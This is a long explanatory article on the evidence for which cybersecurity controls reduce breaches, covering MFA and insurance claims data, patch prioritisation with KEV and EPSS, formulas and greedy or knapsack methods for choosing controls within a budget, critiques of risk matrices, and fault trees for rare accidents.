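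Meyer and colleagues also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers were known to have tried a leaked password, and found that MFA stopped 98.6% of the attempts. Organisations that turn on MFA may be more careful in general, but that is unlikely to explain this result, because the attackers already had the passwords. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's app. Meyer and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells the service.

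The two results can both be right, because an insurance claim can start in many ways that don't involve a login. Suppose 31 of every 100 claims begin with a stolen password that MFA would have made useless, and the rest with unpatched software, a breach at a supplier or an employee's mistake. Perfect MFA would prevent 31 claims and leave 69. The signal strength would be 100/69, or about 1.45, almost exactly what Marsh McLennan found. The true share is unknown because the company did not break its claims down by how attackers got in.

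Woods and Seymour put more weight on patchy implementation. An attacker needs only one way in, so a firm that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts may still be easy to enter. Weak fallbacks have the same effect. According to slides on cyber claims from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, attackers routinely get past MFA when text-message codes or older login methods remain available. Marsh McLennan's figures partly fit this explanation, since requiring MFA for remote logins alone had a signal strength of 1.25, compared with 1.44 for all three uses.

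Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour suggest that the broker works with large organisations, whose attackers have the resources for techniques such as hijacking an employee's phone number. In a Google study, MFA that relied on the user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

Some of the answers may also have been wrong. Insurers had made controls such as MFA a condition of cover, so a client had a reason to answer "yes" even if the rollout was half finished. If enough firms did so, the two groups would look more alike than they were. The Marsh data contain no direct evidence of this, but it is a risk in any self-reported survey with money at stake.

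Chance may also have affected the result. The questions about MFA for administrators and for sensitive data had signal strengths of 0.85 and 0.84, so firms that required it in those cases had slightly more events than firms that didn't. MFA is unlikely to have caused the extra events. If noise and differences between firms can push a useful control's signal strength that far below 1, the 1.44 could easily be wrong by a similar amount.

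This puzzle matters to anyone deciding whether to put MFA on a short list of controls. The Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) at Indiana University needed such a list for local governments and looked for sources with a documented method. Its paper *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* reports that only three qualified: the Community Defense Model, a Microsoft report and Australia's Essential Eight. The researchers gave each CIS safeguard a point for every source that supported it. MFA takes three of the top twelve places, including one for administrator accounts, and prompt software patching takes none. Woods and Seymour come close to the reverse, ranking patching second and finding that MFA is no silver bullet. At least two of CACR's three sources do not compare outcomes at firms with and without a control, so the claims data deserve more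 weight on patching. The account studies of MFA are strong enough that leaving it off a list would be a mistake.

### How a control is implemented

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. The two top-ranked measures, patching speed and attack surface, support this because both reflect how well administrators maintain systems. Backups are another example. A study by the response firm Arete and the research company Cyentia found that ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay the ransom than those without. But victims that could recover their systems paid in 65% of cases, against 84% for those that couldn't.

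Newer claims data show a similar pattern. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection and response, software that detects and responds to intrusions, was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), an account of the same research, adds that automated patching was a stronger signal than patching by severity score alone, and that the quality of staff training mattered more than its frequency.

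Hardening is still first in the 2025 ranking, but much of the order below it has changed. Endpoint detection, monitoring, staff training and incident planning now follow. Managing administrator rights, second in 2023, has dropped out of the top five. Patching is also outside the top five, which counts against Woods and Seymour's placing it second, although one broker's changed list is weaker evidence than agreement across several studies.

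Part of the change comes from wider adoption. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2025, the share of organisations with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Between 90% and 100% now have some form of MFA. When nearly every firm has a control, its presence cannot explain why some firms suffer breaches and others don't, so studies can only compare how well firms implement it.

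The claim that how a control is implemented matters more than whether a firm has it therefore holds only for firms that already have the usual controls, which describes most buyers of cyber insurance. The town council with two IT staff may have no MFA, and for it the 99% figure for single accounts is more relevant than the 9% gain from a better version. Woods and Seymour argue that governments should not mandate specific controls, since mandates ensure that a control is present but not that it is implemented well, but this doesn't follow for organisations that still lack the basics.

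### Whether the controls deserve the credit

A common concern about all these figures is that well-run firms adopt more controls and also suffer fewer breaches for other reasons. For example, in Arete and Cyentia's data, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious bearing on that decision, which victims make after the attackers have got in. Woods and Seymour suspect that MFA was a sign of a mature security programme, which also helped victims recover.

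Marsh McLennan's table has a similar oddity. Patching high-severity flaws within a week had a signal strength of 2.19, while patching critical flaws, which are worse, had only 1.57. Fixing the lesser flaws is unlikely to prevent more attacks. A likelier explanation is that almost any competent firm rushes to fix critical flaws, whereas only unusually well-organised firms, about a quarter of the sample, fix high-severity flaws within a week.

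Incident planning ranked fifth in 2025, which raises the same question. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event, even though a response plan does little to prevent a breach. Marsh says rehearsals encourage good habits and better use of other controls. That may be true, but firms that rehearse may simply be more careful, in which case a careless firm that started to rehearse would see little benefit.

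The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them, so a naive comparison would make their controls look useless or even harmful.

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, which would settle much of this. Insurers' own results are a poor substitute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, compares loss ratios, roughly the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. It reports that the best quarter of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's over eight years, and attributes this partly to the security controls they require and partly to their choice of customers. But choosing safer customers would lower an insurer's losses without making anybody safer, and the paper acknowledges that scholars generally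 doubt that insurers reduce harm.

Woods and Seymour defend the cautious use of correlations where technical knowledge supports them. This seems right for their top two controls. An attacker cannot exploit a service that is switched off or a flaw that has been fixed, so these controls almost certainly reduce risk, though it is uncertain by how much. The argument is weaker for controls that work less directly, such as board oversight.

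Researchers have also favored controls that are easy to measure. An external scan can reveal an open port or an outdated web server, but not who reads the logs or has administrator rights. Researchers have therefore studied controls inside the network less, and a control may rank low or be missing from the ranking only because they have studied it little or not at all. Questionnaires can cover these controls, but they rely on firms' own accounts.

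Most of the numbers come from companies with something to sell, and none of the industry reports went through ordinary peer review. A vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product fails. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top-ranked controls are maintenance work, which is hard to sell. This makes the order of the controls more credible, but not the exact ratios, which outsiders can't recalculate.

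### What practitioners believe

In the summer of 2019, Axon, Erola and colleagues asked 30 security professionals, most with more than ten years' experience, which controls work (*Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, 2021). Participants rated each of the 20 CIS Controls that existed at the time on a five-point scale from very ineffective to very effective. They also named up to three controls as the most effective and up to three as the least effective.

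The results gave almost no ranking of the controls. The typical rating was "effective" for 19 of the 20 controls and "very effective" for limits on administrator privileges. Votes for the best control were thinly spread, with seven each for vulnerability assessment and limits on administrator privileges, and six for incident response. Boundary defences such as firewalls got the most votes for least effective, with five, but several other controls got three or four, and Axon and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion.

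The same participants described many cases in which controls had failed. The researchers suggest that they were rating an ideal version of each control that organisations rarely achieve. One participant gave the example of logs that nobody reads. This fits the claims data, because if most of the difference lies in implementation, asking about a control in general will produce the same answer every time. Participants also tended to give slightly better ratings to controls they thought were less common, perhaps because they had seen them fail less often.

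Participants also repeatedly said that controls depend on each other. One said that a device inventory helps only an organisation mature enough to act on it. Another said that when defences fail, several have usually failed together. Claims data that treat each control in isolation also do not capture these dependencies. The closest thing to a test of a combination in Woods and Seymour's review is a survey of firms in Israel. In that survey, a package of six easily implemented controls, including MFA and prompt updates, was associated with a fall in the share of firms reporting attacks from 80% to 42%. The survey did not report how much each control contributed.

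### Where ranking by data works better

Patching is the area of security where teams use data every day to decide what to fix first. Researchers have published more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, and only about 5% of them are ever exploited, according to the study that Woods and Seymour cite. For years, most organisations ranked vulnerabilities by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. A policy of fixing everything that scores 7 or more covers over half of all published vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, and most of that work goes into flaws that attackers never exploit.

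One remedy is a list of the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021 and ordered federal agencies to fix the entries by set dates. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counts 1,814 entries with due dates as of early December 2026. The list is short enough to act on, but far from complete. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

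Woods and Seymour present KEV as a model of good policy and suggest that it helped make patching so effective. KEV may well help, but one of the studies that ranked patching second is not evidence of this, because it covered claims from November 2018 to June 2021, before the list existed.

The other remedy is to forecast which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that a given vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days, and updates the estimate daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the age of the flaw, the vendor, online discussion and any published attack code. Its makers released a fifth version in June 2026. Empirical Security reports that this version scores 0.633, up from 0.514 for the fourth, on a scale where random guessing scores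 about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

Forecasting suits patching because each vulnerability is a separate case whose outcome is often visible within weeks, and forecasters have hundreds of thousands of cases to learn from. Because a working patch is known to close the flaw, they only have to predict what attackers will do, without working out whether careful firms would have been safe anyway.

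An independent test supports EPSS, with reservations. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the scores that EPSS version 4 and CVSS gave each vulnerability 30 days after publication. It used each system's scores to select 5% of the vulnerabilities, then counted how many of those CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days. Of the vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025, CISA added 40 to KEV within that window. The EPSS selection included 16 of them and the CVSS selection included 5. A random selection would have included about 2.

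Severity scores did badly partly because so many vulnerabilities have the same score. Of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers had to select by publication date. Even the best possible selection among the tied flaws would have caught only 9.

In the first quarter of 2026 the result flipped, with CVSS finding 4 of 11 and EPSS finding 3, but these numbers are tiny and a different tie-break could have reversed them. More worryingly, the two systems together missed over half of the eventual KEV entries in each period. The test also starts late, since 92 of the vulnerabilities published in the 2025 period were already on KEV by day 30, more than twice as many as the 40 that Martinuz and Ceravolo tested the systems on. An organisation that waits a month for better data will be too late for most of the flaws that end up on KEV.

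CISA changed its rules in June 2026, partly because AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS severity scores to set priorities. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four factors that replace them: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on KEV, CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives partial or total control. Agencies must patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors within three days and check whether attackers are already inside. They may leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade.

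Three days leaves little room for delays in updating the list. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that CISA's staff update KEV by hand and usually only on US working days, so a flaw that attackers start using at a weekend can take two or three days to appear. The new factors do add something to EPSS, whose scores ignore an organisation's other defences and the damage an attack would do. The same flaw may be urgent on a public web server and harmless on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. Sunil Gottumukkala, who runs a company that sells patching tools, told Mascellino that knowing attackers use a flaw is only half the job, and that the other half is "whether it matters in your environment."

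## Calculating what each control adds and choosing a set within a budget

Most controls overlap far more than patches do, since a patch closes one flaw whether or not the firm has installed others. The arithmetic for calculating what one more control adds is simple, but organisations usually lack trustworthy numbers for it.

### The formula

The calculation starts from expected loss, which is the probability or frequency of a harm multiplied by its size. A firm that expects one ransomware attack every ten years, at £1 million each, has an expected loss of £100,000 a year. An attack path is one route to a harm, such as a malicious email that leads to a stolen password and then to encrypted files. The path's starting loss is the expected loss along that route before the firm adds any of the controls it is considering.

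A control's effectiveness on a path is the share of the path's loss that it removes when it is the only control there. An email filter with an effectiveness of 0.8 lets through 0.2 of the loss. If another filter removes 0.7 of whatever reaches it, the two together let through 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. For any set of controls *S*, the residual expected loss is

*R*(*S*) = Σₚ *L*ₚ × Πᵢ (1 − *e*ᵢₚ)

where *L*ₚ is the starting loss of path *p* and *e*ᵢₚ is the effectiveness of control *i* on that path. For each path, the formula multiplies the starting loss by (1 − *e*) for every control in the set. It then adds up the paths. A control that does nothing on a path has an effectiveness of 0 there and leaves the product unchanged.

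The marginal risk reduction of one more control, *k*, is the residual loss without it minus the residual loss with it:

*R*(*S*) − *R*(*S* + *k*) = Σₚ *L*ₚ × *e*ₖₚ × Πᵢ (1 − *e*ᵢₚ)

The product at the end is the share of the loss that the existing controls let through, and a new control can only remove loss from that share. When *S* is empty, the formula gives the new control's standalone effect.

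Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, use the same multiplication. They break each attack into steps and multiply the attacker's chance of getting through a step by a factor for each control at that step. They then count only the path most likely to succeed, whereas the formula above adds up all the paths. Adding up all the paths suits a firm that suffers many unrelated attacks and accidents. The most likely path matters more if one determined attacker will look for any way in that is still open.

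### Spending a budget of seven weeks

Suppose a firm has two attack paths, with losses in thousands of pounds a year. Path A, malicious email, has a starting loss of 100. Path B, a supplier's remote connection, has a starting loss of 40. The scarce resource is the security team's time, and the team has seven weeks. It can choose from three controls:

- C1, an email filter, cuts A by 80% and takes 4 weeks.
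- C2, a rival email filter, cuts A by 70% and takes 3 weeks.
- C3, a limit on what the supplier can reach, cuts B by 75% and takes 3 weeks.

| Controls | Weeks | Left on A | Left on B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| C1 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| C2 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| C3 | 3 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| C1 and C2 | 7 | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| C2 and C3 | 6 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| C1 and C3 | 7 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
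| All three | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

A manager who ranks the controls by standalone effect puts C1 (80) first, then C2 (70), then C3 (30). In that order, C1 and C2 take up all seven weeks and leave 46. C2 removes 70 on its own but only 14 after C1, because C1 has already cut path A to 20. C3 takes three weeks, the same as C2, and would have removed 30.

A more careful manager recalculates after each choice and always picks the control that removes the most loss per week. At the start, C1 removes 80/4 = 20 per week, C2 removes 70/3 = 23.3 and C3 removes 30/3 = 10, so the manager picks C2. With C2 in place, C1 would only cut path A from 30 to 6, which is 24/4 = 6 per week, while C3 would still remove 10. The manager picks C3, which leaves a loss of 40 and one unused week, too little time for C1.

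The best set within the budget is C1 and C3, which leaves 30. The careful manager missed it because C2 adds slightly more per week than C1, and by the time it was clear that a week would go unused, it was too late to swap them. With three controls, anyone can find the best set by checking every row of the table.

### When two controls fail together

The figure of 6 left on path A is based on the assumption that the filters fail independently, so C2 catches 70% of what C1 misses, the same share it catches overall. If both vendors instead license the same detection engine and C2 runs an older version, C2 misses everything that C1 misses and some other messages too. Adding C2 to C1 then still leaves 20 on path A. The marginal risk reduction of C2 is zero, although its standalone effectiveness is still 70%. The set chosen from the ranked list now leaves 60 instead of 46.

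This is a shared failure, in which one cause defeats several controls at once, and engineers who run high-hazard plants worry about it a lot. Whether it applies here can't be determined from the vendors' figures. C1 misses 20% of attacks and C2 misses 30%, so both could miss anywhere from 0 to 20%, and C2 could add anywhere from 20 percentage points to nothing. To find out, somebody has to run both filters on the same sample of attacks and count those that get past both. Malacaria and Zhang's model, like most simple ones, assumes that controls fail independently.

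### Diminishing returns and stepwise selection

Submodularity is the mathematical name for the pattern in which each control adds less as others accumulate. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a set of teaching notes, defines it as the property that adding an item to a set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. The formula above always has this property, because each extra control multiplies the remaining loss by a number no greater than 1. Shared failures make the returns diminish faster, but the pattern still holds as long as one working control is enough to stop an attack, because a new control then helps only by stopping attacks that all the others miss.

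The careful manager's method is known as stepwise or greedy selection. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, proved that it achieves at least about 63% of the greatest possible benefit if the benefit shows diminishing returns and no item does harm. The buyer must also choose a fixed number of items that all cost the same, and must know each item's marginal gain.

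Suppose the buyer can choose ten controls. At any point, adding all ten controls from the best set to those already bought would at least close the remaining gap to the best result. Because returns diminish, at least one of those ten must close at least a tenth of the gap, and the buyer always picks a control at least that good. Each purchase therefore leaves at most nine tenths of the gap, and ten purchases leave at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For longer lists, this limit rises towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, which leaves the buyer with at least the 63% guaranteed.

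With more computation, a buyer can get a better guarantee. The buyer tries every possible opening pair of controls, completes each set by repeatedly adding the control that contributes most, and keeps the best result. When choosing ten controls, this raises the guaranteed share of the best possible value from 65% to 73%. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) gives the formula for these figures and proves that no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

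All these percentages measure the loss removed, which can be a poor guide to the loss that remains. If the best set removes 99 out of 100 units of loss, a stepwise buyer can be sure of removing only about 63, and could be left with 37 times as much loss as the best set would leave. In the worked example, the careful manager removed 100 of a possible 110 units, or 91%, and was still left with a third more loss than necessary. The difference between loss removed and loss remaining matters most for harms so bad that people will accept almost no remaining risk.

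The 63% guarantee also fails when controls take different amounts of work. For example, with a budget of 100 weeks, one control might remove 2 for one week's work and another might remove 100 for 100 weeks' work. Stepwise selection picks the small one first because it removes twice as much per week, and then too little time is left for the large one. An easy safeguard is to compare the stepwise set with the best single control that fits the budget and keep whichever removes more, which restores a weaker guarantee.

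### Controls that work only together

Detection and response don't have diminishing returns, because each depends on the other. Suppose a path has a starting loss of 100. An alarm and a response team take two weeks each to set up, and together they cut the loss by 90%, but neither does anything alone. Staff training takes four weeks and cuts the loss by 10%. With four weeks available, someone choosing one control at a time sees no gain from the alarm or the response team, so they pick training, which leaves a loss of 90. The alarm and response team together would have left a loss of 10. The weaker the training, the smaller the share of the possible reduction this stepwise choice achieves, so no minimum share can be guaranteed.

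The product formula can't represent such a pair, because it treats every control as a separate barrier. The share of attacks that detection and response stop together is the share the alarm detects times the share of detected attacks the team stops in time. If the alarm detects 60% and the team stops half of those, the pair stops 30% of attacks. Raising detection to 90% brings the total to 45%, and any improvement in the team's response then stops 50% more attacks than it would have at 60% detection. The inventories at the top of the NSA's ranking pose a similar problem, since other controls depend on them.

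The choice of risk measure can produce the same effect. Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria (2022), in *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, explain their planning tool, CySecTool, with a small network in which an attacker can reach the target directly or through other machines. They measure risk by the attacker's best remaining route and let the defender buy two of four controls. Suppose that undefended steps always succeed. Buying any single control then leaves the risk unchanged, because at least one route is still certain to succeed, so a defender who chooses controls one at a time would see no reason to buy the first. The right pair cuts the attacker's chance of success to 20%, while another pair, whose controls are individually just as strong, leaves it at 100%.

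A practical remedy is to treat controls that need one another as a single item, with one cost and one effect. Someone who knows the controls has to decide which combinations make sense, because a large catalogue has too many to try them all. The 1,014 entries in NIST's catalogue form about half a million pairs and 173 million triples. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) proposes a formal version of this method for catalogues such as NIST's, in which analysts write the dependencies between controls as algebraic rules and generate only the combinations that satisfy them.

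### The budget as a knapsack problem

Choosing controls within a budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must decide what to pack under a weight limit. It is harder than the textbook version, where each item has a fixed value, because the value of a security control depends on which other controls are chosen. The 153 CIS safeguards alone allow more than 10⁴⁶ sets.

In *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment* (2016), Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues applied this idea to a typical small or medium-sized firm, with 27 controls and 36 kinds of attack. They took most of the attacks from public lists of software flaws and added several kinds of social engineering, in which attackers trick people. The controls came from the SANS Top 20. The firm could implement each control at several levels, such as patching weekly or on demand.

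The researchers estimated expected damage for each target by multiplying the impact of a successful attack, the threat, and the share that the controls let through. They then tried to protect the weakest target, reasoning that an attacker can strike anywhere. Controls had a direct cost, which came out of the budget, and an indirect cost in slower systems, retraining and lower staff morale.

The preferred method has two stages. The first solves a small game for each control separately, in which the defender chooses how thoroughly to implement the control and the attacker chooses a target. The solution can mix levels of implementation, such as scanning the most important 30% of devices continuously and the rest at regular intervals. The second stage uses a knapsack calculation to choose among the resulting plans within the budget, taking at most one for each control. Combining all the controls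 into one game would have been more flexible, but would have given the defender around 10¹⁵ options.

| Budget | Best set found |
|---|---|
| 3 | Patching and network firewalls at level 2, basic malware protection and secure configuration, an incident response policy |
| 8 | Patching at the top level, stronger malware protection and configuration, web application firewalls, strict account management, basic inventory and intrusion detection |
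| 16 | Much the same, but with intrusion prevention instead of detection, a better inventory, yearly staff training and a lower level of network firewall |

A bigger budget can remove or downgrade controls as well as add them. The incident response policy is in the best set at a budget of 3 but not at 8, because the other controls in the larger set already prevent most of what it would have prevented. Network firewalls drop from level 2 to level 1 between budgets of 8 and 16, probably because intrusion prevention now provides some of the same protection. A ranked list can't reproduce these changes, because working further down the list only adds controls.

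Organisations may still need an order in which to buy controls, because budgets change during the year and nobody wants to remove a control they have just installed. A dissertation by Muench gives an efficient way to compute a buying policy for when the budget isn't known in advance. The policy does at least as well as the classical stepwise method at any budget large enough to pay for the most expensive item.

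The recommendations from Fielder and colleagues' tool nearly match the UK government's Cyber Essentials, though they say the advice is the same. They set the lowest budget at the cost of all five Cyber Essentials controls at a basic level. The best set at that budget covers four of the five, leaving out access control to run patching and firewalls at a higher level, which fits the claims data on how much implementation matters. Access control enters the best set at a budget of 8.

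This agreement is weaker support for Cyber Essentials than it looks. The researchers worked out each control's effectiveness against each attack themselves, starting from a list written by the same security community, and did not check any of the results against breaches. They also used a genetic algorithm to search for the best set, which improves candidate solutions by trial and error and can miss the best one. Their printed formula adds the effects of different controls instead of multiplying the fractions each lets through. Under that formula, C1 and C2 together would remove 150% of the loss on path A, so the answers make sense only if the individual effects are small.

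The results on indirect costs are more useful. At a budget of 16, the best set left some of the budget unspent because further controls would have disrupted the business more than they protected it. Four controls (patching, firewalls, malware protection and secure configuration) already covered all 36 attacks to some degree, so another control could add only a fraction of its full effect while costing just as much. When the researchers cut indirect costs to a tenth, the best set gained penetration testing and lists of approved programs and websites. Australia puts lists of approved programs among its first four controls, while Britain's five don't include them as a separate item. Different views of how much disruption is acceptable could partly explain this.

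Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. If risk is measured by the attacker's best route, taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, which standard optimisation software can handle. Malacaria and Zhang report that a solver built this way typically finds the exact best set of controls for a network of 20,000 nodes in under four minutes. On a much smaller model of a real utility company, CySecTool takes about ten seconds on a laptop to chart the best set for every possible budget. Managers can use the chart to see where extra spending stops adding much security.

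The effectiveness of the controls still has to be guessed. Malacaria and Zhang say that nobody can observe the true values, so "optimal" in their paper means optimal under the assumed numbers.

### Cox's case against scores and matrices

Most organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating what each control adds. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. People place each threat in a box and prioritise it by the box's colour or score. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, has been the best-known critic of this practice since 2008.

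One of Cox's complaints is that the boxes are too coarse. A box that covers every likelihood from 5% to 25% can treat two threats as equal when one is five times as likely as the other. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A matrix can also put threats in the wrong order. In a two-by-two grid split at a likelihood of 50% and a severity of 50 out of 100, a threat with a likelihood of 10% and a severity of 65 is rated "medium" because its severity is high. Its expected loss is 6.5. A threat with a likelihood of 37% and a severity of 38 is rated "low" because it is in the lower half of both scales, yet its expected loss is about 14. Errors like this are likely when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this is common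 and that a matrix can then be "worse than useless" because a random order would do better.

Multiplying scores causes another problem. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarises a review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommend risk matrices. The review found that the ranking could reverse depending on how the scores were assigned. On a scale where 5 is worst, a threat with 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity gets 9 and outranks one with 4 and 2, which gets 8. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is worst, the threats still get 9 and 8, but the second now ranks as more urgent because lower scores are worse. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends giving them up altogether.

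Cox's other argument is against ranking itself, so better scales would not answer it. A common recommendation is to score every risk-reducing activity and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when the activities' effects are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. For example, two email filters with the same engine will succeed or fail together, so buying the second adds little protection. A score for a single control can't reflect this overlap, however carefully it is calculated. Cox says that scoring systems for terrorism risk, environmental risk and software vulnerabilities all have this defect, and recommends choosing a whole portfolio, as an investor would.

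In experiments on seven attack scenarios, including ransomware and an intrusion into a factory, Malacaria and Zhang compared exact solutions with two simple lists. One list ranked controls by their standalone effectiveness, and the other by how many attack steps they appear on, much like a coverage count. Both lists did worse than the exact solution and were less consistent across the scenarios.

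The researchers also had four language models rate the sets out of 6. When the models could see the attack paths but not the names of the controls, they gave the exact solution an average of 4.77 and the effectiveness list 3.77. When the researchers hid the paths as well, the effectiveness list's average rose to 5.42 and the exact solution's fell to 4.31. Newer models may be harder to mislead, and the study didn't test human reviewers, but anyone who sees only a table of scores has little reason to object to the set with the highest scores.

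Ranking controls works reasonably well if they act on separate paths and each takes a small part of the budget. Sorting them by risk reduction per unit of cost then gives close to the right order. This helps explain why scoring systems work better for patches than for controls in general.

Defenders of matrices reply that a group can fill one in within an afternoon without any data, and that doing so makes managers and engineers tell each other how likely and how bad they think each threat is. That discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating, but the same people could discuss rough probabilities and costs instead, then put their answers into the formula. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, recommends a similar approach, in which managers use their own judgement to review simple quantitative models.

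Quantitative models often rest on the same rough judgements. Malacaria and Zhang converted labels of high, medium and low, for each control's effectiveness and for the confidence in it, into numbers. A control rated high on both is assumed to let through 10% of attacks, and one rated low on both 90%. These numbers are no better supported than the labels, but analysts can combine them along attack paths and vary them to see whether the answer changes.

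### When uncertain numbers reverse the order

The worked example treated every number as exact. Suppose the firm doubts that C1 really cuts the loss on path A by 80%. If the true figure is below 70%, C2 and C3 become the best set. A vendor's test could easily be wrong by slightly more than ten percentage points, which is enough to change which filter the firm should choose. The choice of C3 is less sensitive to error, because buying both filters instead would make sense only if the starting loss on path B were below about 19, less than half the estimate.

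Changing one number at a time can miss errors that matter in combination, so analysts also vary all the uncertain inputs together. They give each input a range, draw random values thousands of times, find the best set within the budget for each draw, and count how often each control is in it. Suppose C1's true effectiveness is equally likely to be anything from 60% to 100%, and C2's anything from 50% to 90%. C2 is then the better filter in about 28% of draws, but C3 is in the best set every time. If the filters fail independently, this is because C3 removes 30, while the weaker filter removes at most 25 once the stronger is in place.

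The number of reversals can overstate the problem. When C2 is the better filter, having chosen C1 costs the firm about £10,000 a year on average. The average cost over all the draws is about £2,800 a year, which is also the most the firm should pay for a perfect test of the two filters before it buys one.

Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, found a similar pattern in a larger case with ten controls and 13 vulnerabilities. They added up to 25% uncertainty to the inputs and looked for the best set at five budgets. At a budget of 10, the best set was controls 1, 3 and 9 when uncertainty was low. Control 7 replaced control 9 at 15% uncertainty, and control 10 replaced control 7 at 25%. Yet average expected damage never changed by more than 2 points on a scale of 100. Controls 1 and 3 were in the best set at every budget and every level of uncertainty,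 and control 2 joined them at budgets of 15 and above.

This suggests that people can pick a short list of good controls without knowing the exact numbers. However, 25% is a mild test, since estimates of MFA's effect range from 31% to 99%, depending on whether the study counted insurance claims or stolen accounts. Fielder and colleagues also gave every control the same degree of uncertainty, and errors in some controls partly offset errors in others. Errors would not offset each other in this way if experts overrated a whole family of controls, such as those that depend on staff noticing something odd.

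The choice of method can also change the answer. An earlier paper, *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015), applied several methods to the same seven controls. At a budget of 18, the two-stage method allocated most effort to malware defences and also selected a software inventory, secure configuration and limits on administrator privileges. The plain knapsack calculation allocated less to malware defences and more to secure configuration, and selected application security instead of the software inventory and privilege limits. The methods differ mainly in how they count disruption to the business. Both sets include malware defences and secure configuration, so a firm could start with those while it decides on the rest.

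An organisation running such tests should vary its assumptions about shared failures as well as the numbers. In the worked example, a shared engine in the two filters only strengthens the case for C3. But these tests cannot reveal an attack path that nobody has listed. If the firm has overlooked a third path with a starting loss of 200 that none of its three controls affects, C1 and C3 will still come out as the best set in every draw. The firm will believe its residual loss is 30 when it is 230, and the control it most needs may not be among the options.

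## Ranking controls against rare catastrophes

Most firms suffer enough attacks to check at least some of their estimates. But nuclear plants, chemical works and mines also have to rank controls against accidents that most of them have never had. By 2005, American reactors had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years, according to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), a manual from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of serious core damage, the fleet would have a 97% chance of running that long without any. If the reactors were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be 76%. Even a record with no serious core damage would therefore be weak evidence that the plants were safe enough, and it would hardly help show which safety systems had prevented accidents.

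Engineers work around this by estimating an accident's probability from the rates of the smaller failures that could cause it. A reactor core may never melt, but pumps fail to start and valves stick often enough for engineers to measure those rates.

### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards. Analysts ask which failures could directly cause the accident, and whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. They repeat the question for each failure until they reach simple events whose probability they can estimate, such as a pump failing to start. They then multiply the probabilities where all the events are necessary, assuming independence, and add them where any one is enough, which is approximately right when the probabilities are small.

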